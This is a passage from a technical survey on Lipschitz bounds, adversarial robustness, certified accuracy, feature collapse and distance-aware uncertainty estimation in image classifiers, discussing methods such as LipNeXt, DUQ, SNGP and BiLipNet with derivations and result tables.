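Adversarial examples give lower bounds on L in the same way, but this bound applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) likewise notes that if two training examples of different classes almost coincide, any classifier that gets both right has a large Lipschitz constant near them.

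The size of L matters only relative to the spacing of the classes, because rescaling the representations changes both by the same factor. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, prove a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The bound is proportional to the length of φ(x) divided by the largest singular value of φ's Jacobian near x, so rescaling the representations doesn't change it.

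A classifier can have a large global Lipschitz constant and still be robust near its data. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* gives the example of a classifier that switches abruptly halfway between two training examples. It has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its output is constant around each example up to the midpoint.

### Whether real datasets leave room

A classifier can keep its answer constant within ε of every example only if examples of different classes are at least 2ε apart. Standard image datasets meet this condition comfortably in ℓ∞ distance. Besides the CIFAR-10 figure given earlier, Yang and colleagues report a minimum separation of 0.737 for MNIST, where the usual ε is 0.1, and 0.180 for a reduced version of ImageNet, where it is 0.005. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the separation is 0.094 and the usual ε is 0.031, after three duplicate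 or very noisy images are removed.

Separation also guarantees that a smooth and accurate classifier exists. Suppose any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, and define one score per class:

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest example of class i) / r.

The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. Moving x by δ changes its distance to any set by at most δ, so each score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. At an example of class y, f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A move shorter than r leaves f_y below 1 and every other score above 1, so the classifier still picks y.

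The proof assumes that the classifier knows every possible example of each class, which no training set provides. It shows that the data do not rule out a robust and accurate classifier, but not that training can find one from a finite sample. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Estimated local constant |
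|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13 |

Adversarial training uses deliberately altered images as training examples. TRADES also adds a penalty when an alteration changes the network's output. The last column gives the largest stretch ratio that a stepwise search found within 0.031 of each test image, averaged over the test images. These ratios use the class scores rather than the representation and measure input distance in ℓ∞, so they can be compared with each other but not with constants from other experiments.

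Smoother networks generally withstood the attack better. But although the gradient penalty and adversarial training reached almost the same local constant, accuracy under attack was twice as high with adversarial training. One likely reason is that robustness also depends on the gap between the scores, which a smoothing penalty can shrink along with the slope.

All three methods for improving robustness reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to current training methods rather than the data. The gap between training and test accuracy supports this explanation, since it was 6 points for ordinary training and 14 to 16 for the three robustness methods. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced TRADES's gap from 14.5 to 11.9 points and raised its accuracy under attack to 52.3%.

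### Training networks with a small constant

The mildest form of control is a Jacobian penalty, which adds the size of the Jacobian at each training image to the training objective. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes in those images, but it may still be highly sensitive at points between them, so the penalty doesn't bound L.

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan penalise the largest singular value of each weight matrix instead. They leave out the classification layer because they want a representation that stays robust when someone trains a new classifier on it. In a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, leaving out that layer increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example more than penalising every layer did, and reduced accuracy less.

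Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so every linear layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the product bound limits the whole network to 1. In the earlier two-layer example, this means dividing both matrices by 2, which gives diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). The product bound falls from 4 to 1, but the true constant falls from 1 to 0.25. The network now shrinks every distance between inputs with positive coordinates to a quarter, although the original network already met the limit of 1.

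Orthogonal layers avoid this waste. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, and multiplying by it preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does. Training has to keep W orthogonal while changing it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish three ways to do so:

- A penalty on the size of WᵀW − I pulls the matrix towards orthogonality but leaves it only approximately orthogonal.
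- A formula can convert unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which in two dimensions produces a rotation.
- The training algorithm can move W along the curved surface that the orthogonal matrices form, so that it never leaves the surface.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the last method in an image classifier with up to two billion parameters. It also replaces the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with an operation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The new operation preserves the length of every vector, but it can still map different inputs to the same output, since 3 and −3 both become 3.

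A convolution combines each pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it does nothing more than shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions without convolutions, by shifting some channels one step and then combining the channels with an orthogonal matrix.

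Networks with residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output, can also have a limited Lipschitz constant, and they obey a lower bound too if the layer's own contribution is small enough. Transformers are harder to control because their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on products of inputs. Standard attention therefore has no finite global constant, and its local constant can grow with the size of the input. Modified versions with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

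### What these networks can guarantee

Suppose the function from an input to its class scores has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 distance. If the input moves by δ, the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 · L · δ. The √2 arises because one score can rise while the other falls. The predicted class therefore cannot change within a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

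This is a certified radius, which guarantees that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. The gap between the scores means little without L, as Brau and colleagues show with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network gave the image a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 reduced the gap to zero, which implies a stretch ratio of at least 100 for the scores. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

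Certified accuracy at radius ε is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and for BRONet, an orthogonal network from 2025. Some versions were trained on additional images from a generative model.

| Network | Generated images | Accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
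|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

LipNeXt is best in every column except one. Among networks without generated images, the older design AOL reached 49.0% at 108/255, but its ordinary accuracy was only 71.6%.

On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt had an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255, compared with a certified accuracy of 40.7% for the best BRONet. A second LipNeXt, trained for larger input changes, had an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network in the comparison.

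These radii are small. The smallest, 36/255, is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.14. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness level. A change of length 1 spread over an image of 224 × 224 pixels changes each value by about the same amount. Every layer of LipNeXt up to the representation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a change of 0.14 in the input moves the representation by at most 0.14. Whether that is a short distance depends on how far apart the classes are in representation space.

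Randomised smoothing is the main alternative, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it with Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for ℓ2 changes. Smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes a majority vote. This works with any classifier, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and, according to Hu and colleagues, needs thousands of classifier runs or more per image. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) places random noise inside a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. It reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75, compared with 26.1% for standard smoothing. Its guarantee applies to the scores averaged over the internal noise.

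More training data also helps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses certified accuracy as a conservative estimate of true robustness. Brau and colleagues summarise its main measurement on CIFAR-10 as a gain of about 5% in certified accuracy for each doubling of the training set. The generated images in the table have a similar effect, but steady gains require exponentially more data.

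A certificate is only as reliable as its value of L. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that exploited flaws in the code of one such system, GloRo. The program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Methods that approach the singular value from above avoid the error caused by stopping early, but rounding can still undermine a proof that assumes exact arithmetic.

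### The constant function

A network satisfies every upper bound if its representation φ(x) is the same vector k for every input x. All stretch ratios are then 0, and the inequality holds for any L ≥ 0. Every class mean is also k, so every representation is at distance zero from every prototype. The certified radius is unlimited because no change to an image can alter the prediction. On CIFAR-10, this classifier is right for only one image in ten, since the ten classes are equally common.

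## Lower bounds that keep different inputs apart

A lower bound, which keeps every stretch ratio at or above some m greater than zero, rules out the constant function. For an example prototype w, it gives

‖x − w‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(w)‖ / m,

so a representation close to φ(w) can come only from an input close to w.

A similar result holds for a class mean. Let x₁, …, x_n be the training inputs of class c, and let V_c be the average of ‖φ(x_i) − μ_c‖². For any input x, the average of ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² equals ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² + V_c. Applying the lower bound to each pair then gives

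‖φ(x) − μ_c‖² ≥ m² · (average of ‖x − x_i‖²) − V_c.

An input more than √V_c / m away from every training example of the class therefore cannot be mapped to the class mean. If m is 0.5 and √V_c is 1, this threshold is 2. If m is 0, the right-hand side is never positive, so the bound allows an input at any distance to be mapped to the class mean.

### Feature collapse

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this failure, in which an input unlike the training data gets a representation like those of the training data, feature collapse. It differs from neural collapse, in which the representations of training examples from one class gather at their class mean. A network could gather the representations of its training images tightly and still send unfamiliar images elsewhere, or leave each class widely scattered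 and still give random noise the same representation as a training photograph.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a toy problem to show why ordinary training does not prevent feature collapse. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂. If its representation is x₁, then (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same representation, although the training data contained nothing like (1, 1000).

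Whether ignoring x₂ is a fault depends on what x₂ measures. In a medical record, a value of 1000 might be an alarming test result, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. A lower bound forces the network's representation to change in both cases, which can make accurate classification harder.

### Different images that share a representation

Feature collapse also occurs with photographs. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, 2019) adjusted the pixels of one photograph, x₁, until its representation nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph, x₂. In an ordinary 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the adjusted image usually still looked like x₁.

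The adjusted image is evidence against both bounds. It is close to x₁ in pixel space but has a distant representation, so the stretch ratio for that pair is large. It is far from x₂ but has nearly the same representation, so the ratio for that pair is near zero. This second fault is called excessive invariance, because the representation stays the same when the input changes in ways that matter. Engstrom and colleagues point to similar observations by Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019.

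In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, the same search produced images that resembled x₂. It could not match x₂'s representation while staying near x₁, and the representations came close only when the limit on pixel changes was far larger than the one used in training. Closeness in representation therefore agreed better with similarity as people judge it. This does not establish a lower bound in terms of pixel distance, because the images shared x₂'s main features without matching its pixels.

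Feature collapse can occur even on unfamiliar inputs that nobody searched for. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022), in *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning*, write that random noise can have a representation nearly identical to those of training examples. They also found that one pretrained network assigned 99% of uniform noise images to a single class with high probability. This is weaker evidence of feature collapse, because a linear classification layer can be confident about a representation far from every class mean.

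### A lower bound from residual blocks

A residual block computes f(x) = x + g(x), where g is the layer's own contribution. Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant α below 1. The contribution of g can then cancel at most a fraction α of the difference between two inputs:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − α) · ‖x − x′‖.

It can also add at most the same fraction, which gives the upper bound

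‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) · ‖x − x′‖.

These factors multiply from block to block, so N blocks in a row satisfy

(1 − α)^N · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^N · ‖x − x′‖.

With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the two factors are about 0.35 and 2.59, so the upper bound on the stretch ratio is about 7.4 times the lower bound. With α = 0.5, the factors are about 0.001 and 57.7, and the upper bound is 59,049 times the lower bound. The network is still bi-Lipschitz, but the input distance gives almost no information about the representation distance.

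The lower factor 1 − α is the best possible, because g(x) = −αx attains it. The appendix of Smith and colleagues gives 1/(1 + α) instead, but this example contradicts it. With α = 0.5, the block halves every distance, while their formula gives a lower factor of two thirds. At α = 1, the block sends every input to zero. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) therefore guarantees the two-sided bound only when the largest singular value of each weight matrix is below 1. The upper bound holds without that condition.

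### Distance as a measure of uncertainty

If unfamiliar inputs stay away from the class centres, the distance to the nearest centre can serve as a warning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built a classifier on this idea, called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). For each class it multiplies the representation by a weight matrix W_c and compares the result with a centre e_c, which is a running average of W_c φ(x) over the class's training examples. The score of class c is

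k_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2dσ²)),

where d is the number of coordinates in e_c and σ controls how quickly the score falls. The score is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and treats the input as unfamiliar if even that score is low.

Training pulls each example towards its own class centre and away from the others, but it places no constraint on other inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add a gradient penalty,

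λ · (‖∇ Σ k_c(x)‖² − 1)².

Here ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to the input, so the length of the gradient is how fast the total score changes in the steepest direction. The penalty discourages lengths both above and below 1. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a one-sided version that discouraged only lengths above 1 left the model certain in regions far from the data. With the two-sided version, the model was no longer certain in those regions.

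The gradient penalty still does not guarantee a lower bound. The total score is a single number, so its gradient has only one direction at each input. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, but it gives the same output for inputs that differ only in x₂. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative for this reason.

The tests of DUQ mixed familiar and unfamiliar images and measured the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. After training on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, DUQ separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.861 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The penalty contributed little, since DUQ reached 0.948 without it. The penalty mattered more when the familiar images came from CIFAR-10 and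 the unfamiliar ones from SVHN, raising the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowering accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. A single ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.906, which was better than DUQ without the penalty.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combine two changes in a method called SNGP. They replace the classification layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training representations. They also apply spectral normalisation to the residual blocks, which means that after each training step they scale down any weight matrix whose largest singular value exceeds a limit c, so that this value equals c. The table gives results for a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The two middle columns give the area under the precision–recall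 curve when uncertainty is used to separate CIFAR-10 from each unfamiliar dataset, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0 | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 |
| DUQ | 94.7 | 0.973 | 0.854 | 8.7 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0 | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9 | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 |
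| SNGP | 95.9 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 |

On SVHN, either change alone brings most of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, whose images are harder to tell from CIFAR-10's, the Gaussian process helps more than spectral normalisation, and using both works best. SNGP also helped a language model detect requests outside the 150 services it had learned, raising the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969.

### Why the bound does not cover these networks

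The residual-block bound cannot explain the image results, because the networks do not meet its conditions. Liu and colleagues set c = 6 for their image network, since tighter limits on convolutional layers reduced its performance. A limit of 6 permits g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output x + g(x) zero for every input. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, adds more stretching. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that these layers had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12 in trained networks, and that 95% of the constants for individual channels were above 1. Even a limit that satisfies the condition may guarantee very little. With α = 0.95, the bound guarantees only that ten blocks preserve about 10⁻¹³ of the distance between two inputs.

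A more basic obstacle is that image classifiers almost always reduce the number of dimensions. Smith and colleagues prove that no function that does this can be bi-Lipschitz on the whole input space. In a network that turns 3,072 numbers into 64, the Jacobian at any image maps at least 3,008 independent directions to zero, so a tiny step in any of them leaves the representation almost unchanged.

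Repeating such steps produces a distant image with nearly the same representation. A step of length ε changes the representation by an amount of order ε², so N steps in roughly the same direction cover a distance of about Nε and change the representation by at most about Nε². Halving the step length and doubling the number of steps keeps the distance but halves the change, so the stretch ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero.

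The theorem applies to all possible inputs, but a lower bound may still hold on a smaller set. Although the function that maps (x₁, x₂) to x₁ collapses each vertical line to a point, it shrinks distances on the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ only by a factor of √2. Realistic images occupy a small part of pixel space, so a classifier might keep them apart even if it maps some unrealistic images to the same representation. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can roughly preserve distances after a large reduction in dimensions. This claim depends on the particular data, so supporting it requires measurements as well as a theorem about blocks.

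Networks usually reduce the size of an image by computing a value at every position and then discarding some of the values, such as those in every second row and column. This preserves broad patterns but can erase fine detail. For example, alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide become a uniform image. Smith and colleagues prove that a residual block with α below 1 preserves at least a fixed fraction of the distance between the broad patterns in two images, provided that broad patterns dominate the difference between the images.

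In tests on FashionMNIST, that condition held for 86% of inputs but for only 18% to 54% at later layers. The contraction that the proof relies on was much more common. It held in every case tested when α was below 1, and in at least 85% of cases at each layer when the limit was 3, 6 or 9, or when there was no limit. Ordinary images may therefore stay apart even in networks without a guarantee.

Smith and colleagues searched for exceptions by repeatedly moving an image in directions that kept its representation nearly fixed. They found distant images with similar representations, even when they allowed only broad changes. Filtering out fine detail after every block stopped the search from finding such images through broad changes, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

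### Whether the preserved distance means anything

A lower bound in pixel distance helps detect unfamiliar images only if pixel distance tracks what makes an image unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds together to favour meaningful distances over pixel distances, but both bounds use the same measure of input distance. They therefore allow the same range of representation distances for two changes of equal ℓ2 length, even if one replaces the subject of a photograph and the other alters only its background.

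Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, suspect that this explains one of their results. They trained several models on MNIST with different strengths of regularisation, rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, and measured how well uncertainty identified the errors. If these methods work because they preserve distances, stronger regularisation should improve the uncertainty estimates. For DUQ, stronger regularisation went with worse estimates (correlation −0.83). The only clear positive correlation, 0.76, came from a method that trains the network to keep enough information to reconstruct its input.

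They also compared how well methods separate correct predictions from errors on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, measured by AUROC. An ensemble scored 0.850, SNGP 0.833, an ordinary network 0.782, DUQ 0.773 and DDU 0.673. DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), combines spectral normalisation with an estimate of how densely training representations surround a new one. An input can evidently lie in a familiar region and still get the wrong label, so detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are separate tasks.

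DUQ has also been hard to scale. Postels and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which they attribute to class centres becoming noisy when each of the 100 classes has few examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but attributes it to the gradient penalty. In that paper, training succeeded after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning, which supports the gradient penalty explanation but does not rule out noisy centres.

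DUQ and DDU remain in use. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, includes both and describes DDU's representation as approximately bi-Lipschitz. A network that reduces dimensions can have this property only on a restricted set of inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes such methods as attractive when speed is critical, but repeats the warning from Postels and colleagues that their reliability depends on architecture and training.

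### Networks with certified two-sided bounds

Some newer networks satisfy both bounds by construction. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, use blocks F that satisfy

(F(x) − F(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ m · ‖x − x′‖².

The left-hand side is at most ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ · ‖x − x′‖, so dividing by ‖x − x′‖ gives the lower bound. Wang and colleagues' network, BiLipNet, alternates these blocks with orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. They certify each block as a whole instead of multiplying the limits of its matrices. When they fitted a step function using networks with certified factors of 0.1 and 10, BiLipNet came much closer to the theoretical optimum than networks with spectral normalisation.

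*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) sets the bounds of the whole network with two numbers, a and b. For a single input number x, the construction uses a convex function G whose second derivative is at least 1/b, and defines y(x) as the value of y that maximises xy − G(y). At the maximum, G′(y) = x, so y(x) has slope 1/G″(y), which lies between 0 and b. Adding ax to y(x) gives a function whose slope lies between a and a + b. The same construction works with many inputs, with a neural network as G.

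These bounds are tight. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi fitted the line y = 50x with networks whose certified Lipschitz constant was capped. Once the cap reached 50, their network fitted the line exactly, but a network with spectral normalisation needed a cap of about 100. However, their network must solve an optimisation problem to compute each output. They prove an upper bound for a solver that stops early, but they prove the lower bound only in the limit and otherwise support it with experiments.

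Both designs output as many numbers as they take in, so neither can compress an image into a short representation by itself. Much of the later work is outside image classification. *LOInK* (2026) builds on BiLipNet to calculate robot joint positions, and *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) extends two-sided bounds to systems that change over time. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) compresses its inputs and seeks the bounds only on the surface where the data lie. It encourages these bounds with a training penalty but does not certify them.

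Another approach is to preserve distances except those caused by changes that should not matter. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (2026) discusses models that give the same output to inputs related by a chosen symmetry and keep all other inputs apart. For example, the order in which a program lists the points of a three-dimensional shape should not affect the output. This avoids some meaningless distances, but only for changes that a designer can specify exactly, which is much harder for a change of background in a photograph.

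### The conflict with neural collapse

Exact neural collapse rules out any lower bound, because different training inputs of one class then have a stretch ratio of zero. Trained networks collapse only approximately, and the two bounds limit how far they can go. For any set of points, the average squared distance to their mean is half the average squared distance between pairs. Let W_φ be the average squared distance from a training representation to its class mean, and W_x the same quantity for the inputs themselves. Applying the lower bound to every pair within a class gives

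W_φ ≥ m² · W_x.

Let T_φ and T_x be the average squared distances to the overall mean, across all classes. Applying the upper bound to every pair gives T_φ ≤ L² · T_x. Dividing one inequality by the other gives

W_φ / T_φ ≥ (m / L)² · W_x / T_x.

The left-hand side is the within-class share of the representations' variance, and collapse drives this share towards zero. The bound depends on L and m only through their ratio, L/m.

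A two-sided bound allows tight clusters only if L/m is large. For example, if 90% of the variance in the pixels lies within classes, ten residual blocks with α = 0.1 and no reduction in dimensions have L/m of at most 7.4, so at least 1.6% of the variance in the representations must remain within classes. With α = 0.5, the minimum is about three parts in ten billion, which is too small to prevent collapse in practice. Reducing the within-class share from 90% to 0.01%, roughly the level reported for MNIST in the 2020 experiments, would require L/m to be at least 95.

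The same tension appears in DUQ, where the classification loss draws training examples towards their class centre while the gradient penalty keeps them from reaching it. A class score peaks at the centre, so its gradient there is zero. If an example sits exactly on its centre and the other scores are negligible, the total score has almost no gradient and the example incurs nearly the full penalty λ.

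DUQ's class matrices partly relieve this tension. The representation φ(x) can preserve differences between images of a class, and W_c can remove those differences before the comparison with the centre e_c. But W_c can also remove the difference between a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, so a lower bound on φ does not carry over to the distance from e_c.

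## Small perturbations that carry an input to another class centre

Neural collapse conflicts with the lower bound and does not guarantee the upper bound. In an ordinary network whose training images have representations clustered tightly around their class means, a barely visible change to an image can move its representation from one class mean to near another.

Su and colleagues measured this movement in two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data, well beyond the point of zero training error, and then attacked the training images. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step:

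x ← x + α · sign(∇ loss), followed by moving any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit.

Because the attack uses only the sign of each derivative, each step raises or lowers every colour value by the same amount, α. Su and colleagues used ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. For comparison, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to each value. On a CIFAR image, this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, equal to the attack's maximum.

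### From one class mean to another

With the noise added, scatter, angles and agreement with the nearest-mean rule stayed so close to their values for clean images that Su and colleagues left the noise results out of their plots. PGD, by contrast, reduced accuracy to zero. When the researchers grouped the attacked images by their true class, the representations of each class no longer gathered at a point, and the class means were no longer evenly spread.

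Much of the pattern returned when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by predicted class. For example, the mean representation of all images that the network now classified as ships pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the real ships. The researchers call this "cluster leaping". They describe the angles between these matching means as small, with 0.2 radians (11.4 degrees) as a yardstick. The clean means of different classes are 96.4 degrees apart. The matching means were less similar in length than in direction.

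On average, the perturbed representations ended up in the direction of a particular wrong class, even though PGD raises the loss for the correct class without specifying a replacement. The attack could instead have succeeded by pushing representations into the empty space between clusters.

Such an attack produces some wrong classes far more often than others, which distorts any measure of even spacing. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class. They pushed images from each class towards the next class in the list, and images from the last class towards the first, so every class received the same number of images. The attack succeeded on every image. The means of the moved representations were again spread at even angles, close to the directions of the clean means. But the lengths of these means remained unequal, and individual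 representations scattered around them much more than clean ones do.

The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Weaker attacks caused less disruption, and the disruption grew steadily as the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255.

### Reading a stretch ratio off an attack

Suppose an attack within the 8/255 limit moves a representation by 10 units. The input has moved by at most 1.74, so the stretch ratio is at least 10/1.74, and the Lipschitz constant L is at least 5.7. If the input moved by less than 1.74, the ratio is higher.

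In a fully collapsed ten-class network, class means lie 1.49r apart, where r is the distance from each mean to their common centre. By the bound, moving a representation from one class mean exactly to another therefore requires L to be at least 0.86r.

Random noise of the same length gives a much lower ratio. To see why, consider the position of the representation along the line between two class means. For a small input change δ, this position shifts by roughly g · δ, where g lists its derivatives with respect to the 3,072 colour values. An attack that changes every value by ε in the most effective direction shifts it by

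ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₃₀₇₂|).

Under random noise with standard deviation ε, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is only

ε · √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g₃₀₇₂²).

If all the derivatives have the same size, the attack moves the representation √3072, or about 55, times as far as noise typically does along the same line. When the attack moves it 10 units, noise typically moves it 0.18 units, and the stretch ratio falls from 5.7 to about 0.1. Ten class means span nine directions. Even if the network were equally steep in all nine, noise would move the representation within them by only about 0.54 units, compared with the 5 units needed to reach the boundary if the means are 10 units apart.

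Drawing more random samples hardly helps, because under the same assumptions fewer than one in ten million would produce even a tenth of the attack's effect.

### Where in the network the movement happens

The attack affects the early layers much less, and the movement between classes emerges in the later layers. Su and colleagues computed class means at every layer and classified each image by the nearest mean. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, this rule still classified about 40% of attacked images correctly in the early layers, on both training and test data, although the full network got none of the attacked training images right. In these early layers, attacked images were also as tightly clustered as clean ones.

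In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) based a defence on a similar observation. They compare an image's representation with the class means at several layers. If the overall match is poor, they treat the image as attacked and classify it by a vote among three middle layers. For an ordinary ResNet-18 attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255, the defence raised accuracy from 4.9% to 46.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 80.0%. Adversarial training reached 50.7% under attack and 78.5% on clean images.

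These figures do not show that the early layers are robust. Both studies used attacks designed to change the network's final output, not to move early representations towards a wrong class mean. An attacker who knew that the classification came from middle layers could target those layers directly. Sun and colleagues also chose the layers by their accuracy on attacked images, which favours the method.

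In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) found that some adversarial examples never clearly leave their original class. They attacked two small networks for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10. At each hidden layer, they searched the training images from the original and predicted classes for those whose representations were nearest to the adversarial example's, and counted how many came from the original class.

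The results depended on the attack. The perturbation sizes in the table are averages for the CIFAR-10 network, and the last column describes the general tendency across the three networks.

| What the attack minimises or limits | Pixels changed | ℓ2 length | Largest single change | Neighbours in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 10 | 2.19 | 0.81 | Slightly more from the wrong class |
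| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 66 | 0.29 | 0.11 | Often more from the original class |
| ℓ2 length | 429 | 0.21 | 0.04 | Often more from the original class |
| Largest single change (PGD) | 1,023 | 1.46 | 0.03 | Mostly from the wrong class |

This result is compatible with cluster leaping, which Su and colleagues observed under PGD. The attacks' different objectives probably explain much of the contrast. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks minimise the change needed to cause an error, so they can stop as soon as the representation crosses the boundary, where it may be about as close to its old class as to its new one. PGD keeps raising the loss until its last step, which carries the representation deeper into the wrong class.

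An attack that stops at the decision boundary can give a larger stretch ratio (the distance the representation moves divided by the size of the input change) than one that reaches the other class mean. If two class means are 10 units apart and an ℓ2 input change of 0.21 moves a representation 5 units to the boundary, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 23.8. A PGD input change of length 1.46 that moves the representation the full 10 units shows only that L is at least 6.8.

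Pócoš and colleagues also found that clean images were closer, on average, to the class the attack would move them to than to the other wrong classes. In two-dimensional projections, adversarial examples mixed with ordinary test images, but noise images that the network assigned to a class with at least 95% confidence did not.

### How much tighter clusters could help

If attacks carry representations from one cluster to another, tighter and more widely separated clusters might seem to be the remedy. A short calculation shows how much they can achieve. Let a representation start a distance s from its own class mean, and let every other class mean lie at least D from that mean. An input change of length δ moves the representation by at most L · δ, so it stays closest to its own mean whenever

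s + L · δ < D/2.

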